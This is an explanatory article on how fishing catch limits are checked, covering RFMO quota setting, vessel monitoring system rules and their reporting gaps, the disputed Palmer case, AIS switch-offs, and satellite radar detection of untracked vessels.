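# Vessel monitoring, observers and satellite tracking as checks on fishing limits

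## Catch limits and what has to be checked

Fisheries monitoring means finding out what fishing vessels do at sea and how much they catch. Each government does this for its own waters and its own fleet. For fish that several countries pursue, governments also work through regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs), treaty bodies whose member states set rules for fishing in a region, mostly on the high seas. For many valuable species, the rules include a catch limit, which is the total weight of a stock that vessels may catch in a period, usually a year. A stock is a population of one species that managers treat as a unit. To check whether fleets keep to the limit, authorities use satellite position reports, observers and cameras on board, inspections in port and at sea, and images from space.

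### From scientific advice to a vessel's quota

Southern bluefin tuna is a convenient stock to follow because the RFMO in charge, the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), publishes each step. In 2011 its members agreed to use a management procedure, a rule fixed in advance that turns data on the stock into a recommended catch, to guide the limit. The limit is now set in three-year blocks. In 2023 the scientific committee ran the current version of the procedure, which recommended 20,647 tonnes (t) a year for 2024–2026, 3,000 t more than in the previous block. The committee also checked whether anything exceptional had happened that would make the result unsafe to use, and found no evidence of it (CCSBT 2023).

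At the 2026 meeting, however, the scientists counted the 2025 figure for catch per unit of effort (how much fish a given amount of fishing brings in) as an exceptional circumstance because it was so high. They judged the risk to the stock to be low and kept their recommendation of 23,647 t a year for 2027–2029, which the members of CCSBT adopted.

Members bargain over how to divide the total. For 2024–2026, CCSBT (2025) lists 7,341 t each for Japan and Australia, 1,477 t each for Korea and Taiwan, and 1,296 t for New Zealand. Japan and Australia together hold about 71% of the total. At a meeting it hosted in Bali in October 2025, Indonesia asked for a larger share and argued that the system was unfair to developing countries. The members left the shares unchanged, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin tuna catch* (2025). Atlantic bluefin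 quotas are set in the same two stages. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas used a management procedure to set the eastern limit at 48,403 t a year for 2026–2028, up 19.3%, and agreed on new national quotas only after what ICCAT (2025) called "long and intense discussions". The European Union received 25,164 t, a little over half, as World Fishing's *ICCAT boosts EU bluefin tuna quota* reported.

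Each government then shares out its quota at home. Australia, for instance, sets aside 5% of its southern bluefin allocation for recreational fishing and divides the commercial catch among holders of transferable fishing rights. Each right is worth an equal portion of the season's total. Other countries give quotas to named vessels or companies, or let the whole fleet fish until the national quota is used up.

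### Who has authority over a vessel

Who may enforce a catch limit depends on where the vessel is. In an exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast, the coastal state controls fishing. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, it sets the allowable catch and may board, inspect and arrest foreign vessels and take them to court. It must release an arrested vessel and its crew promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond, and it may not imprison anyone for a fisheries offence unless the states concerned have agreed otherwise.

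The high seas begin where the EEZs end. With few exceptions, a ship there is subject only to the authority of its flag state, the state that registers it. Another government with clear grounds to think that the flag state has lost control of a vessel may report the facts to that state, which must then investigate. The United Nations' *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement* gave inspectors from other member countries a right to board, though the flag state still has the first right to decide what happens next.

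When the vessel comes in to land its catch, it enters a port state's territory. The 1995 agreement confirms that a port state may inspect documents, gear and fish on any vessel that enters voluntarily, and may forbid the landing if it establishes that the vessel took the catch in a way that undermines the conservation rules.

The flag state's primary role makes catch limits harder to check in three ways. First, the flag state has a conflict of interest. It holds the national quota and also collects the logbooks and position reports that would reveal an overrun, and a strict finding reduces the catch available to its own fleet. Second, *Tracking Fishing Vessels Around the Globe*, a guide to satellite tracking from the American non-profit The Pew Charitable Trusts, notes that an RFMO or coastal state generally cannot prove a high-seas offence from tracking data alone, because the flag state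 must still investigate. Third, owners can avoid a state's inspectors by registering their vessels in a state that has none. In 1993 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) approved a treaty on high-seas fishing vessels whose preamble treats reflagging as a known means of avoiding conservation measures (text published by the UK government, 2019).

### What the figures have to add up to

A catch limit exists to cap the number of fish that die, so a verifier has to account for all of them, including those that never reach a port:

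**total removals = reported landings + reported transshipments not yet landed + discards that die + unreported catch**

Landings are fish brought ashore. Transshipments are transfers of catch from a fishing vessel to another vessel, often a refrigerated carrier. They count here only until the carrier unloads, so that the same fish aren't counted twice. Discards are fish that the crew throws back, often dead. Unreported catch is fish that a vessel kept but left out of its reports, or recorded as another species or a smaller weight. An inspector can check landings and transshipments by comparing the paperwork with the fish, but discards and unreported catch leave little or no paperwork, so somebody has to observe or estimate them.

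A hypothetical fleet has a quota of 10,000 t. It reports 9,200 t landed and 600 t transferred to carriers still at sea, for a total of 9,800 t, or 98% of the quota. Its government reports full compliance. But the crews also threw back 700 t of undersized fish that died, and some skippers landed 900 t at night without declaring it. Total removals are therefore 11,400 t, which is 14% over the quota. Even if the fleet had never caught the undeclared 900 t, the dead discards would still have put it over the quota, at 10,500 t.

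Whether those 10,500 t would count as a breach depends on what the limit covers. If it covers landings only, the honest fleet has obeyed the rule, but the stock has still lost more than the scientists allowed for. Some commissions write their limits to avoid this. ICCAT limited mortality of shortfin mako sharks in the South Atlantic to 1,000 t. Members of the southern bluefin commission (CCSBT) have agreed to define "all sources of mortality" to include discards and recreational fishing, and later guidance added unreported or uncertain catch and deaths among released fish, according to a New Zealand paper to the commission. Each country has to keep its "attributable catch" within its allocation, and CCSBT defines that catch as the part of the country's fishing mortality that counts against the allocation.

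Even reported catches need careful comparison with the limit. CCSBT's *Secretariat Review of Catches* (2024) put the world catch of southern bluefin at 18,173 t for 2023, against a limit of 17,647 t. The difference of 526 t does not establish an overrun, because the catch figure is for the calendar year and the limit is for the fishing season, and members may carry some unfished quota forward from one season to the next. The commission's compliance review therefore compares each member's total mortality with its "total available catch", the allocation after such adjustments.

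### Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing

Officials usually call failures in this system illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing. FAO (2001) defined each of the three terms separately in its plan of action on IUU fishing.

- Illegal fishing breaks a rule that binds the vessel. It may have no permission to be in a country's waters, or it may fly the flag of an RFMO member and ignore that RFMO's measures.
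- Unreported fishing is fishing that a vessel fails to report, or misreports, when national law or an RFMO's procedures require a report.
- Unregulated fishing is mostly fishing outside the club: a vessel with no nationality, or with the flag of a non-member, works in an RFMO's area in a way that contravenes its measures. The term also covers fishing on stocks that no measures protect, if it is inconsistent with the flag state's duty to conserve them.

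The categories overlap only partly. A vessel that exceeds its quota but records its whole catch is fishing illegally, even though its reports are accurate. FAO also conceded that some unregulated fishing violates no international law, so estimates of IUU fishing that add the three categories together do not measure law-breaking. In the sum above, "unreported catch" has to be wider than FAO's term. It must include fish taken by a non-member's vessel with no duty to report, because those fish are also removed from the stock and missing from the records.

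### The facts a verifier needs

To fill in the four terms for one vessel, a verifier needs to know which vessel it is, where it is, what it is doing there, how much of which species it is catching, and where it delivers the fish. Under the 1995 United Nations agreement, flag states have separate duties for reporting and verification. They must require their vessels to record and report position, catch and fishing effort. They must also require verification of the catch through means such as observers, inspections, unloading reports, supervision of transshipment and market statistics. The table matches the main checks to the five facts.

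| Check | Which vessel | Where | Doing what | How much of which species | Delivered where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logbook: the skipper's own record | Yes | As claimed | As claimed | As claimed | Sometimes, as claimed |
| Vessel monitoring system (VMS): a sealed terminal that reports position to authorities | Yes | Yes | Inferred from movement | No | Port calls only |
| Automatic identification system (AIS): an open radio broadcast to prevent collisions | As broadcast | As broadcast | Inferred from movement | No | Port calls only |
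| Satellite images | Rarely | At the moment of the image | Rarely | No | No |
| Observer on board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the fishing the observer watches | Transfers during the trip |
| Electronic monitoring: cameras and sensors on deck | Yes | Yes | Yes, in view of the cameras | Partly: species and counts, weight by estimate | Transfers in view |
| Supervised transshipment | Both vessels | Place of transfer | The transfer only | Amount transferred | The receiving vessel |
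| Boarding at sea | Yes | At the time of boarding | At the time of boarding | Fish on board | No |
| Port inspection | Yes | No | From gear and records only | Fish still on board or unloading | The port |
| Catch documents that travel with the fish | Yes | As certified | No | As certified | Yes |

Catch weight is the hardest item to check. Position data are plentiful and fairly cheap, but The Pew Charitable Trusts caution that VMS alone cannot show conclusively even that a vessel is fishing, unless the terminal is linked to gear sensors or cameras. Analysts infer fishing from the vessel's speed and course. Port inspectors can weigh only the fish that are landed. Discards are thrown overboard at sea, so verifiers depend on observers and cameras to check their weight.

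Most rows also depend on the accuracy of the row they are checked against. A logbook entry of 40 t of albacore is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger if the VMS track places the vessel on the albacore grounds that week and the catch weighs close to 40 t on the port scales.

### Detection and punishment

Finding an overrun does not stop the next one unless it costs the owner something. In the simplest model, an owner who weighs up the odds will keep to the limit only if

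**probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating**

Suppose a trip over quota earns an extra $200,000 and authorities detect one such trip in ten. The penalty then has to exceed $2 million to deter it. If the flag state punishes only half of the detected offences, the owner's chance of being penalised falls to one in twenty, and the penalty has to exceed $4 million. Better cameras and satellites raise the chance of detection, but the chance of a penalty remains zero where no one prosecutes.

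The 1995 United Nations agreement requires sanctions severe enough to discourage violations and to deprive offenders of what they gained. By the arithmetic above, the second requirement is much weaker than the first, because an owner who only has to hand back the $200,000 one time in ten still makes a large profit overall.

### Compliance with a limit that is too high

These checks can show whether fleets stay within a catch limit, but not whether the limit is low enough. A fleet can pass every inspection while the stock declines if the scientists misjudged the stock or the members agreed to a higher limit than the scientists advised.

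South Pacific albacore, a tuna that longline vessels catch, is a current example. The western Pacific's tuna commission has adopted a harvest strategy with a baseline of 56,096 t a year, while vessels took roughly 65,000 t in 2024 in the waters it covers. The strategy lets the limit fall by no more than 5% in each three-year period, so the limit will stay above the baseline in the coming years, according to Saving Seafood. If the limit started at 65,000 t, it would take three full cuts to fall below the baseline, and until then vessels could comply fully and still catch more than the baseline.

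Monitoring indirectly affects the level of the limit, because the scientists who recommend it work from the catch and effort that fleets report. Their estimates are already uncertain. The 2026 assessment put southern bluefin at 28% of its original reproductive output, with a range of 21% to 37%. A false logbook can therefore both hide an overrun and distort the data used to set the next limit.

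## Position reports from vessel monitoring systems

In a vessel monitoring system (VMS), a sealed terminal on board reports the vessel's position by satellite to an office on land every few hours. The United States began using one in 1988 to locate vessels that fished the North Pacific with driftnets, long nets that hang loose in the open sea, and check that they kept out of restricted areas. At first only about 1,000 foreign driftnet vessels had to carry the terminals. By 2007 more than 5,000 fishing vessels had them, according to *Leveraging Technology and the Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)*, a page by the US fisheries service's Office of Law Enforcement.

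All five tuna RFMOs now require VMS, but they differ on which vessels must carry it, how often those vessels report, and who sees the reports.

### The path of one report

The terminal works out its position from navigation satellites and creates a short message with the vessel's identity, its latitude and longitude, and the date and time of the fix. Some terminals add speed and course, and a few can also send catch reports. A communications satellite, usually one run by Inmarsat, Iridium or Argos, relays the message to a service provider on land. The provider passes it to the flag state's fisheries monitoring centre, where software plots the position on a chart.

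Under some RFMOs, the live report goes no further than the flag state's centre. Others require the centre to forward it to the RFMO's secretariat. In a centralized system, the secretariat gets reports as they come in, either directly from the service provider or through the flag state's centre. In many systems, an official can also "poll" a terminal by sending it a command to report its position immediately.

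The current rule of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC), *Resolution 25/02 On the Vessel Monitoring System (VMS) Programme* (2025), requires a terminal that nobody can override or feed false positions. The terminal must be inside a sealed unit, with official seals that show whether anyone has opened it. The master must not block the antenna, cut the power or remove the terminal from the vessel.

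A broken seal is useful as evidence only if an inspector examines it. An intact seal does not show that the terminal is still on the right vessel. If someone moves the terminal to another boat without opening it, it will report that boat's positions as those of the original vessel.

### What can happen between two reports

The IOTC rule allows an error of less than 500 metres in each position. The time between reports leaves far more room. A vessel moving at 10 knots (10 nautical miles an hour) with a four-hour reporting interval covers 40 nautical miles between fixes. If two successive fixes are 40 miles apart, the vessel must have steamed straight from one to the other. If they are only 20 miles apart, it had another 20 miles of travel to spend on a detour, and could have strayed from the straight line between them by as much as

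**½ × √(40² − 20²) ≈ 17 nautical miles**

A vessel that reports its position every four hours can fish in a closed area without reporting a position inside it. A typical purse seine set, in which a vessel encircles a school of tuna with a net, takes about three hours (Koehler 2022, *RFMO Vessel Monitoring Systems*). A vessel that reports from 5 miles outside the boundary can reach the line in half an hour, make a three-hour set just inside it, and return to its starting point in time for the next report. The chart will show a vessel that barely moved for four hours, which an analyst might find suspicious but which doesn't prove that the vessel crossed the line.

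With a two-hour interval, at least one position report would fall within a three-hour set. Partly for this reason, Koehler, writing for the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation, a coalition that includes seafood companies, scientists and environmental groups, recommended a maximum interval of two hours.

### Centralized and national systems

When Koehler compared ten treaty bodies in March 2022, only two had centralized systems. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) has run one since April 2009. The commission phased it in because some small vessels had trouble complying, and members with fleets in the north-west of its area committed to joining by the end of 2013. The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organization (SPRFMO), which manages species other than tuna, runs the other. Four others, including those for the north-west and north-east Atlantic,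 relied on national systems but required flag states to forward the reports to their secretariats, in some cases within 24 hours.

The table compares the two centralized systems with three tuna commissions whose members run their own national systems: IOTC, ICCAT in the Atlantic, and the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) in the eastern Pacific. The IOTC row shows the 2025 rules. The other rows show the rules as of March 2022, including a change IATTC had scheduled for 2023.

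| RFMO | Vessels covered | Reporting interval | Who receives the reports | If the terminal breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCPFC | All fishing vessels on the high seas of its area | 4 hours; 30 minutes for purse seiners during closures for fishing around floating objects | Flag state and secretariat at the same time | Manual report every 6 hours; return to port after 30 days, or 45 in exceptional cases |
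| SPRFMO | All authorised fishing vessels | 1 hour for bottom gear or within 20 nautical miles of an EEZ; otherwise 4 hours | Secretariat, through the flag state or at the same time as the flag state | Manual report every 4 hours; repair within 60 days |
| IOTC | 24 m and longer; smaller vessels if they fish outside their own EEZ | 4 hours | Flag state; secretariat only for vessels in a pilot | Manual report every 4 hours; repair within a month, or at the next port call on a longer trip |
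| IATTC | 24 m and longer | 4 hours for longliners; 2 hours for others | Flag state; from 2023 the secretariat also receives past data every two months | Repair within a month, or at the next port call on a longer trip |
| ICCAT | Over 24 m; over 15 m if authorised to fish beyond national waters | 2 hours; 1 hour for purse seiners | Flag state; secretariat too for eastern bluefin | Manual report at least daily; repair within a month |

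Who receives the position reports matters most for enforcement. Under a purely national system, the secretariat cannot tell whether a vessel has stopped reporting unless the flag state chooses to tell it. IATTC's scientists now receive complete records, which are useful for estimating fishing effort, but these can be up to 90 days old and so are of no use to a patrol vessel.

Coastal members of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) can see position reports from vessels on the high seas up to 100 nautical miles beyond their EEZs, and members with patrols at sea can get reports in near real time. Seventeen members have asked the commission to extend its vessel monitoring system into their own waters.

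SPRFMO's version is weaker than the label "centralized" suggests. A member may route the reports through its own monitoring centre first, so the secretariat does not necessarily hold an independent copy. However, SPRFMO is stricter about repairs, as a vessel cannot start a new trip until the secretariat has received four consecutive scheduled positions from the repaired terminal.

When a vessel's terminal breaks, the rules replace its automatic reports with manual reports from the skipper. A WCPFC vessel can continue this way for 30 days, and at 10 knots it can travel 60 miles between reports. An ICCAT vessel that reports once a day can travel 240 miles at that speed. IOTC gives vessels one month to repair a terminal, but a vessel already on a longer trip can wait until it next enters port. Longliners that transfer their catch to carriers at sea can delay that port call for a long time.

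### IOTC's slow move towards a shared system

A shared system for the Indian Ocean has been under discussion for some time. A 2002 IOTC resolution called for a pilot satellite system by January 2004, and members then set up national systems. IOTC's *Outcomes of the 29th Session of the Commission* (2025) records that members adopted Resolution 25/02 at a meeting in La Réunion on 13–17 April 2025. The resolution kept the 24-metre threshold and four-hour interval given in Koehler's comparison, and added two ways to send reports beyond the flag state.

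When a vessel first appears in another member's EEZ on a trip, and is neither authorised to fish there nor merely passing through, the flag state must alert that member by emailing it the vessel's position. The coastal state must keep the information confidential and destroy it once the flag state has explained what the vessel was doing and the data are no longer needed for compliance. The flag state is encouraged, but not required, to keep sending positions while the vessel remains there. It also makes the first judgement on whether the vessel is in transit, so a coastal state may never learn of a vessel that its flag state wrongly classed as passing through.

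The other addition is a pilot of a regional system, in which participating vessels report to the secretariat at least every four hours. The IOTC published a design in March 2025, with Australia, Seychelles and the Philippines as volunteers (IOTC 2025). The pilot would test both routes, taking some data from national centres and some directly from the service providers. Where the terminals allow it, operators would receive an alert when a terminal loses power, something covers its antenna, or somebody opens its casing.

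The design's estimated communication cost was $0.07 per position. Six reports a day would cost about $153 per vessel per year, and hourly reports about $613. Staff, software and hosting are extra, but the cost of more frequent reports is small for a large tuna vessel.

The design also lists automatic checks on incoming data, such as requiring latitude to be between −90° and +90° and speed to be between 0 and 100 knots. These checks catch corrupted messages but would not detect a false position at a plausible location in the ocean.

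Funding was still the main obstacle to the pilot in May 2026. Some members supported the pilot, while others did not want it to affect the 2027 budget, according to IOTC's *Report of the 23rd Session of the Compliance Committee* (2026). The committee recommended a voluntary pilot, subject to a decision on funding. A week later, the full commission endorsed the committee's recommendations, and Australia offered to help the secretariat and interested members advance the project, according to IOTC's *Report of the 30th Session of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission* (2026). ISSF welcomed the agreement and described the pilot as funded by the commission, Fish Focus reported.

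A voluntary pilot will test the technology better than it tests compliance, because a government that wants to hide its fleet's movements can stay out. Members postponed a proposal that would have applied to everyone. Seychelles' *On the Vessel Monitoring System (VMS) Programme* (2026) pointed out that only flag and coastal states can see VMS data, and proposed that vessels in members' waters also keep an open radio broadcast (AIS) running.

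### What WCPFC's secretariat can see

WCPFC's system offers the best evidence of what centralization achieves, because its secretariat publishes figures every year. On 19 May 2026, 1,850 vessels were reporting to it, about 58% of the 3,197 on the commission's active register, according to WCPFC's *Annual Report on the Commission Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026). Registration authorises a vessel to fish in the area, but some registered vessels do not fish there in a given year, so the other 42% were not necessarily evading monitoring. The 2026 count also covers less than five months, while the figure for the whole of 2025 was 2,104.

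WCPFC requires its system to receive each position within 90 minutes of the terminal generating it. Between January 2025 and April 2026, 92% of reports met that standard. The monthly figure dropped to 73% in July 2025, probably because the company that runs the software had a processing problem. The company fixed the fault quickly and lost no data. The 92% figure measures only whether reports arrived on time, not how many vessels failed to report at all or whether the positions were accurate.

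Terminal audits come closer to testing whether reported positions are true. WCPFC requires each member to periodically inspect a representative sample of the terminals on its own vessels and report the results. Members declared that 1,503 vessels had fished beyond their national waters in 2025. The secretariat had received no audit report since 2011 for 392 of these, or 26%. Japan had 261 of the 392 vessels, the Philippines 67, China 49 and Korea 15.

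These numbers are tentative because the declarations for 2025 were incomplete when the secretariat wrote its report. An annex to the report gives a count of 1,686 active terminals on vessels that fished, which would lower the unaudited share to 23%. The rule requires audits of only a sample of terminals, so a missing audit report is not evidence of tampering. But about two-thirds of Japan's terminals in that annex had no audit on file, so the secretariat has little basis beyond their continued signals for confirming that they are intact.

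### Vessels that fished and vessels that were tracked

The secretariat also compares the number of vessels each member says fished beyond its own waters with the number the system tracked. The two should roughly agree, and they do for China (356 reported, 366 tracked) and Korea (145 and 147). Japan reported 355 vessels, but the system tracked only 313.

WCPFC gives two possible reasons for differences such as the 42 missing vessels. Vessels may have left gaps in their VMS reports, or they may have fished in a foreign EEZ that the commission's system does not cover. A Japanese longliner licensed to fish in such a zone counts as "fished" because it was outside Japan's waters. If it stayed in that zone all year, it could report faithfully to Japan and the coastal state and still never appear in the commission's system.

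A country can also have more vessels tracked than declared as having fished without any vessel breaking a rule. Taiwan had 456 vessels tracked and 10 declared as having fished, but it had filed declarations for only 10 of its 550 registered vessels. The system also tracks fuel tankers, fish carriers and support vessels, which may not have caught anything. National totals cannot show whether a particular vessel broke a rule, so an official has to check its track, licences and logbook to find out.

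### Why a missing signal rarely leads to a penalty

When a patrol finds a vessel that is not reporting as it should, the patrol's government can ask the flag state to investigate under the WCPFC convention. Between 2019 and May 2026, most such requests about VMS concerned missing reports, and in most of them the flag state found no infraction. Only a few ended in a warning or a sanction.

Many of the vessels probably had done nothing wrong. The signal passes through several companies' equipment, and the secretariat describes faults at almost every stage:

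- Some Inmarsat terminals need a downloaded code that tells them to report to the commission. If the code lands in the wrong memory slot, the terminal answers when polled but sends nothing by itself.
- The commission's software has to fetch data from one large provider, CLS, instead of receiving them automatically. Large requests sometimes timed out and left holes in the record.
- In April 2026 a technical fault at another provider, SkyMate, delayed reports from the vessels that use its terminals. The commission eventually received all of them.
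- A vessel may be reporting to its national centre while nothing reaches the commission. The secretariat regularly finds cases in which the flag state had not noticed.

A vessel that isn't reporting may also be in port, in its own country's waters or outside the commission's area. Members can enter such explanations in an online tool that lists every vessel's reporting status. Since June 2025 the secretariat has also sent members a daily email naming vessels that have missed two reports in a row. Quick notice helps because a provider's logs and a skipper's memory are easier to check after a day than after a year.

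Since April 2025, members have been able to fill gaps themselves by uploading missing positions to the commission's database, up to 300 at a time and within 31 days of the missing report. At six reports a day, 300 positions would cover 50 days at sea for one vessel. Between January 2025 and April 2026, 196 vessels had manual positions on record, including 58 from the Philippines and 47 from China. The secretariat had no record of a terminal audit since 2016 for 24 of the vessels that provided manual positions.

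The software checks each upload and accepts the data only after the member has corrected any errors, which helps catch mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point. The upload restores a genuine record if a national centre received the positions at the time; otherwise, the new entries rest on what the vessel or its government claims. The secretariat's report describes no routine comparison of uploaded positions with an independent source.

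A finding of "no infraction" can therefore mean that the flag state traced the fault to a service provider, or that it accepted an explanation nobody else could test. WCPFC's published totals do not separate the two, so the low number of sanctions is equally weak evidence of honest fleets and of a cover-up.

### When the flag state holds the record

Even in WCPFC's centralized system, the flag state audits terminals, supplies missing positions and investigates alleged violations. In systems where position reports go only to the flag state, it also holds the only live copy of the data. The government being checked therefore controls most of the evidence that could be used against its fleet.

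Governments have reasons for keeping position data in national systems. Positions reveal where a company finds fish, which its rivals would like to know. A national system is also enough for a flag state that wants to enforce the rules. The US Office of Law Enforcement, for example, uses VMS records to track violators and as evidence in prosecutions. The difficulty arises when another country accuses a vessel and the vessel's flag state produces a record that clears it.

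In January 2020 a New Zealand air force patrol photographed the *Palmer*, a Russian longliner, in Antarctic waters that were closed to fishing. Russia's VMS record placed the ship about 800 nautical miles away. A vessel travelling at 10 knots would need 80 hours to cover that distance, so a delay of a few hours between reports could not explain the difference. Either New Zealand had misidentified the ship or the position record was false.

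The waters fall under the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose VMS rules are, on paper, among the strictest anywhere. Koehler reported in 2022 that they require hourly reports, official seals, and terminals that prevent the input or output of false positions. But the reports go first to the flag state, which then forwards them to the secretariat. The flag state has up to four hours to forward them for some exploratory longline fisheries, and until ten working days after the vessel has left the area for all other fisheries.

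CCAMLR's follow-up rules mainly cover missing reports. The flag state must contact a vessel that has sent no data for 12 hours, and must have an official examine the terminal if this happens more than twice in a year. The secretariat notifies the flag state after 48 hours without data. A terminal that sent false positions every hour, on schedule, would not trigger any of these steps.

New Zealand asked CCAMLR to put the *Palmer* on its list of IUU vessels. Russia disputed the evidence. CCAMLR decides by consensus, so Russia's objection kept the vessel off the list.

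If the record was false, sending a copy of each report directly to the secretariat would have exposed positions altered at the national centre, because the two copies would have differed. But if the crew had moved the terminal to another ship, or somebody had modified it to transmit false coordinates, the secretariat and the flag state would have received the same false report. To detect those methods, somebody has to observe the vessel itself, as the New Zealand patrol did.

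## Finding vessels that do not report their position

Like the air force crew that photographed the *Palmer*, several kinds of satellite can detect a ship without its cooperation, and they cover far more sea than an aircraft can. To work out which ships in a satellite image are not broadcasting their position, analysts compare the image with signals from the automatic identification system (AIS). They use AIS because anyone can receive it, while governments keep most VMS records confidential.

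### The open broadcast

An AIS transmitter broadcasts a ship's identity and position by radio every few seconds so that nearby ships can avoid a collision. Shore stations and satellites also pick up these signals, so AIS has become the main public record of where ships go.

A VMS terminal has to stay on, but an AIS transmitter is not always compulsory. The rules vary with the country and the vessel's size and activity. The European Union requires AIS on fishing vessels longer than 15 metres, according to Seguin and Mouillot in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*. Many vessels elsewhere do not have to carry a transmitter, and some that carry one may turn it off, for example in waters with pirates.

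A vessel missing from public AIS data is often called a dark vessel. It may have no AIS transmitter, its crew may have switched the transmitter off, or it may be broadcasting normally in crowded coastal waters, where satellites receive the signals poorly. In any of these cases, the vessel may still be reporting to its own government by VMS.

### Switched-off transmitters

Gaps in an AIS track often have technical causes. In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) tried to identify the deliberate gaps in a record of 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent in 2017–2019. They considered only gaps of at least 12 hours, more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in areas where satellites normally receive more than 10 positions a day from each vessel. They counted a gap as a suspected switch-off if satellites had received at least 14 positions in the 12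 hours before it, a sign that reception had been good. In a test on labelled gaps, 86% of those the rule flagged were deliberate.

The rule flagged 55,368 gaps, which hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of fishing vessels' time in the study area. The lower figure counts at most two weeks of each gap. Over 40% of the hidden hours were in four places: next to Argentina's EEZ (16%), in the north-west Pacific (13%), next to the EEZs of West African countries (8%) and off Alaska (3%).

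Crews in these places probably had different motives. The Alaskan gaps came from American trawlers, which US authorities could still follow by VMS, so the crews were most likely hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. Tuna purse seiners did not broadcast their positions for 10.7–20.6% of their time, the highest share of any major gear. Distance from pirate attacks was the best predictor of where they stopped broadcasting.

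There is more reason for suspicion off Argentina. The *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times beside the Argentine zone before the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with fishing illegally inside the zone. Across the whole dataset, switch-offs by longliners peaked at or just beyond 200 nautical miles from shore, where most EEZs end. Fishing also clusters near some of these boundaries, but Welch and colleagues found that the waters next to the zones of Argentina, Russia and Peru had a larger share of the switch-offs than of the fishing.

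A gap in a vessel's position signal may be innocent even if it hides a meeting with another ship. One crew switched off their vessel's transmitter but left a second one running on the fishing gear, and its signal revealed a meeting with a refrigerated carrier. The flag state confirmed that the two ships had transferred catch, and both were authorised to do so.

Deliberate switch-offs also account for only part of the fishing that AIS misses. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes to these switch-offs 11–16% of the unseen fishing activity there, and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage. A vessel that never transmits leaves no gap to analyse, so finding it takes a sensor that works without AIS.

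### Radar, cameras, night lights and radio signals

Satellite radar sends pulses to the sea and measures what bounces back. A ship reflects more of the pulse towards the satellite than the surrounding water, so it appears as a bright spot. The method, synthetic aperture radar, works in darkness and through cloud. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites supply free images with a resolution of about 20 metres, enough to show a ship as a few bright pixels but not to show its shape.

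Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, measured how often vessels with known AIS positions appeared in satellite radar images. They detected more than 95% of vessels over 50 metres, about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, and 60% of those between 15 and 20 metres, but missed most of the smaller ones. Wood and fibreglass reflect less radar than metal, and a rough sea brightens the background, which can make a small boat harder to detect.

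Sentinel-1 takes radar images of most coasts but little of the open ocean. Some radar images of the high seas do exist, and Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) used them in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*. They found that between September 2019 and January 2020, about 35% of longline activity north of Madagascar came from vessels without AIS, compared with 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

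Optical satellites take ordinary photographs, so they need daylight and a clear sky. The free Sentinel-2 images have pixels 10 metres wide, so a 15-metre boat fills one or two of them. Some commercial satellites take images with pixels less than a metre wide, fine enough to recognise certain types of fishing vessel.

Night-light sensors pick up the lamps that some boats use to attract squid. The sensors respond to brightness, so a small boat with powerful lamps is easier to find than a large trawler with ordinary deck lights.

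Radio detection locates a ship from its own transmissions, such as its navigation radar. The French company Unseenlabs does this with a single satellite at a time, according to Mönch's *Unseenlabs selected by ESA to join the Copernicus Contributing Missions Program*. The method can still locate a ship whose crew has stopped broadcasting AIS but keeps the radar on to avoid collisions.

| Sensor | What it detects | Smallest vessel | How often it passes | What defeats it |
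|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar (Sentinel-1) | Objects that reflect more strongly than the sea | About 15 m, with many misses below 25 m | About every 6 days in 2017–2021, with two satellites | Rough seas, sea ice, non-metal hulls, vessels close together |
| Optical | The vessel itself, and its type in sharp images | Depends on pixel width: 10 m for Sentinel-2, under 1 m for some commercial satellites | About every 5 days for Sentinel-2; commercial satellites can take images to order | Cloud, haze, darkness |
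| Night lights | Bright lamps | Depends on the lamps | Nightly | Cloud, or fishing without lamps |
| Radio emissions | Signals such as navigation radar | Depends on the transmitter | Depends on how many satellites the operator has | Switching off every transmitter |

The time between passes limits what any of these satellites can prove about one vessel. Suppose a radar satellite passes over a fishing ground every six days and a vessel spends two days there. If the vessel arrives at a random time, the chance that a pass falls within its visit is

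**2 days ÷ 6 days = 1/3**

The chance of detecting the vessel is at most one in three, because the radar may pass overhead and still miss it. For a 15–20-metre boat, which the radar has a 60% chance of detecting on each pass, the overall chance falls to 20%. With a single satellite passing every 12 days, it is 10%. Satellite orbits are also predictable, so a skipper can look up the next pass and leave before it.

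This problem affects estimates for a whole fleet much less. If 300 vessels each spend two days out of every six on the fishing ground, at random times, an average of 100 will be there at any moment, and satellite images will show an average of 100 if the radar misses none. Satellites are therefore much better at measuring how heavily a fleet uses an area than at catching a particular poacher.

### How researchers counted the untracked fleet

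Paolo and colleagues used this kind of averaging to map industrial activity in coastal waters around the world from 2017 to 2021. Their 753,030 Sentinel-1 images covered more than 15% of the ocean. They estimated that this area contained over three-quarters of industrial activity at sea.

Their software first looked for pixels that were unusually bright for their surroundings. It flagged a pixel as a possible vessel if

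**brightness > local average + n × local standard deviation**

They set *n* between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period, to keep the detection rate for small vessels steady as the images changed. They then removed oil platforms, wind turbines and other objects that stayed in the same place, along with anything within a kilometre of the shore. They also had to exclude cars, because radar misplaces fast-moving objects and can show a car on a coastal highway in the sea, more than a kilometre from the road.

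A neural network then discarded false detections and estimated each vessel's length. This left 23.1 million detections over the five years, or about 63,300 vessels at any given moment.

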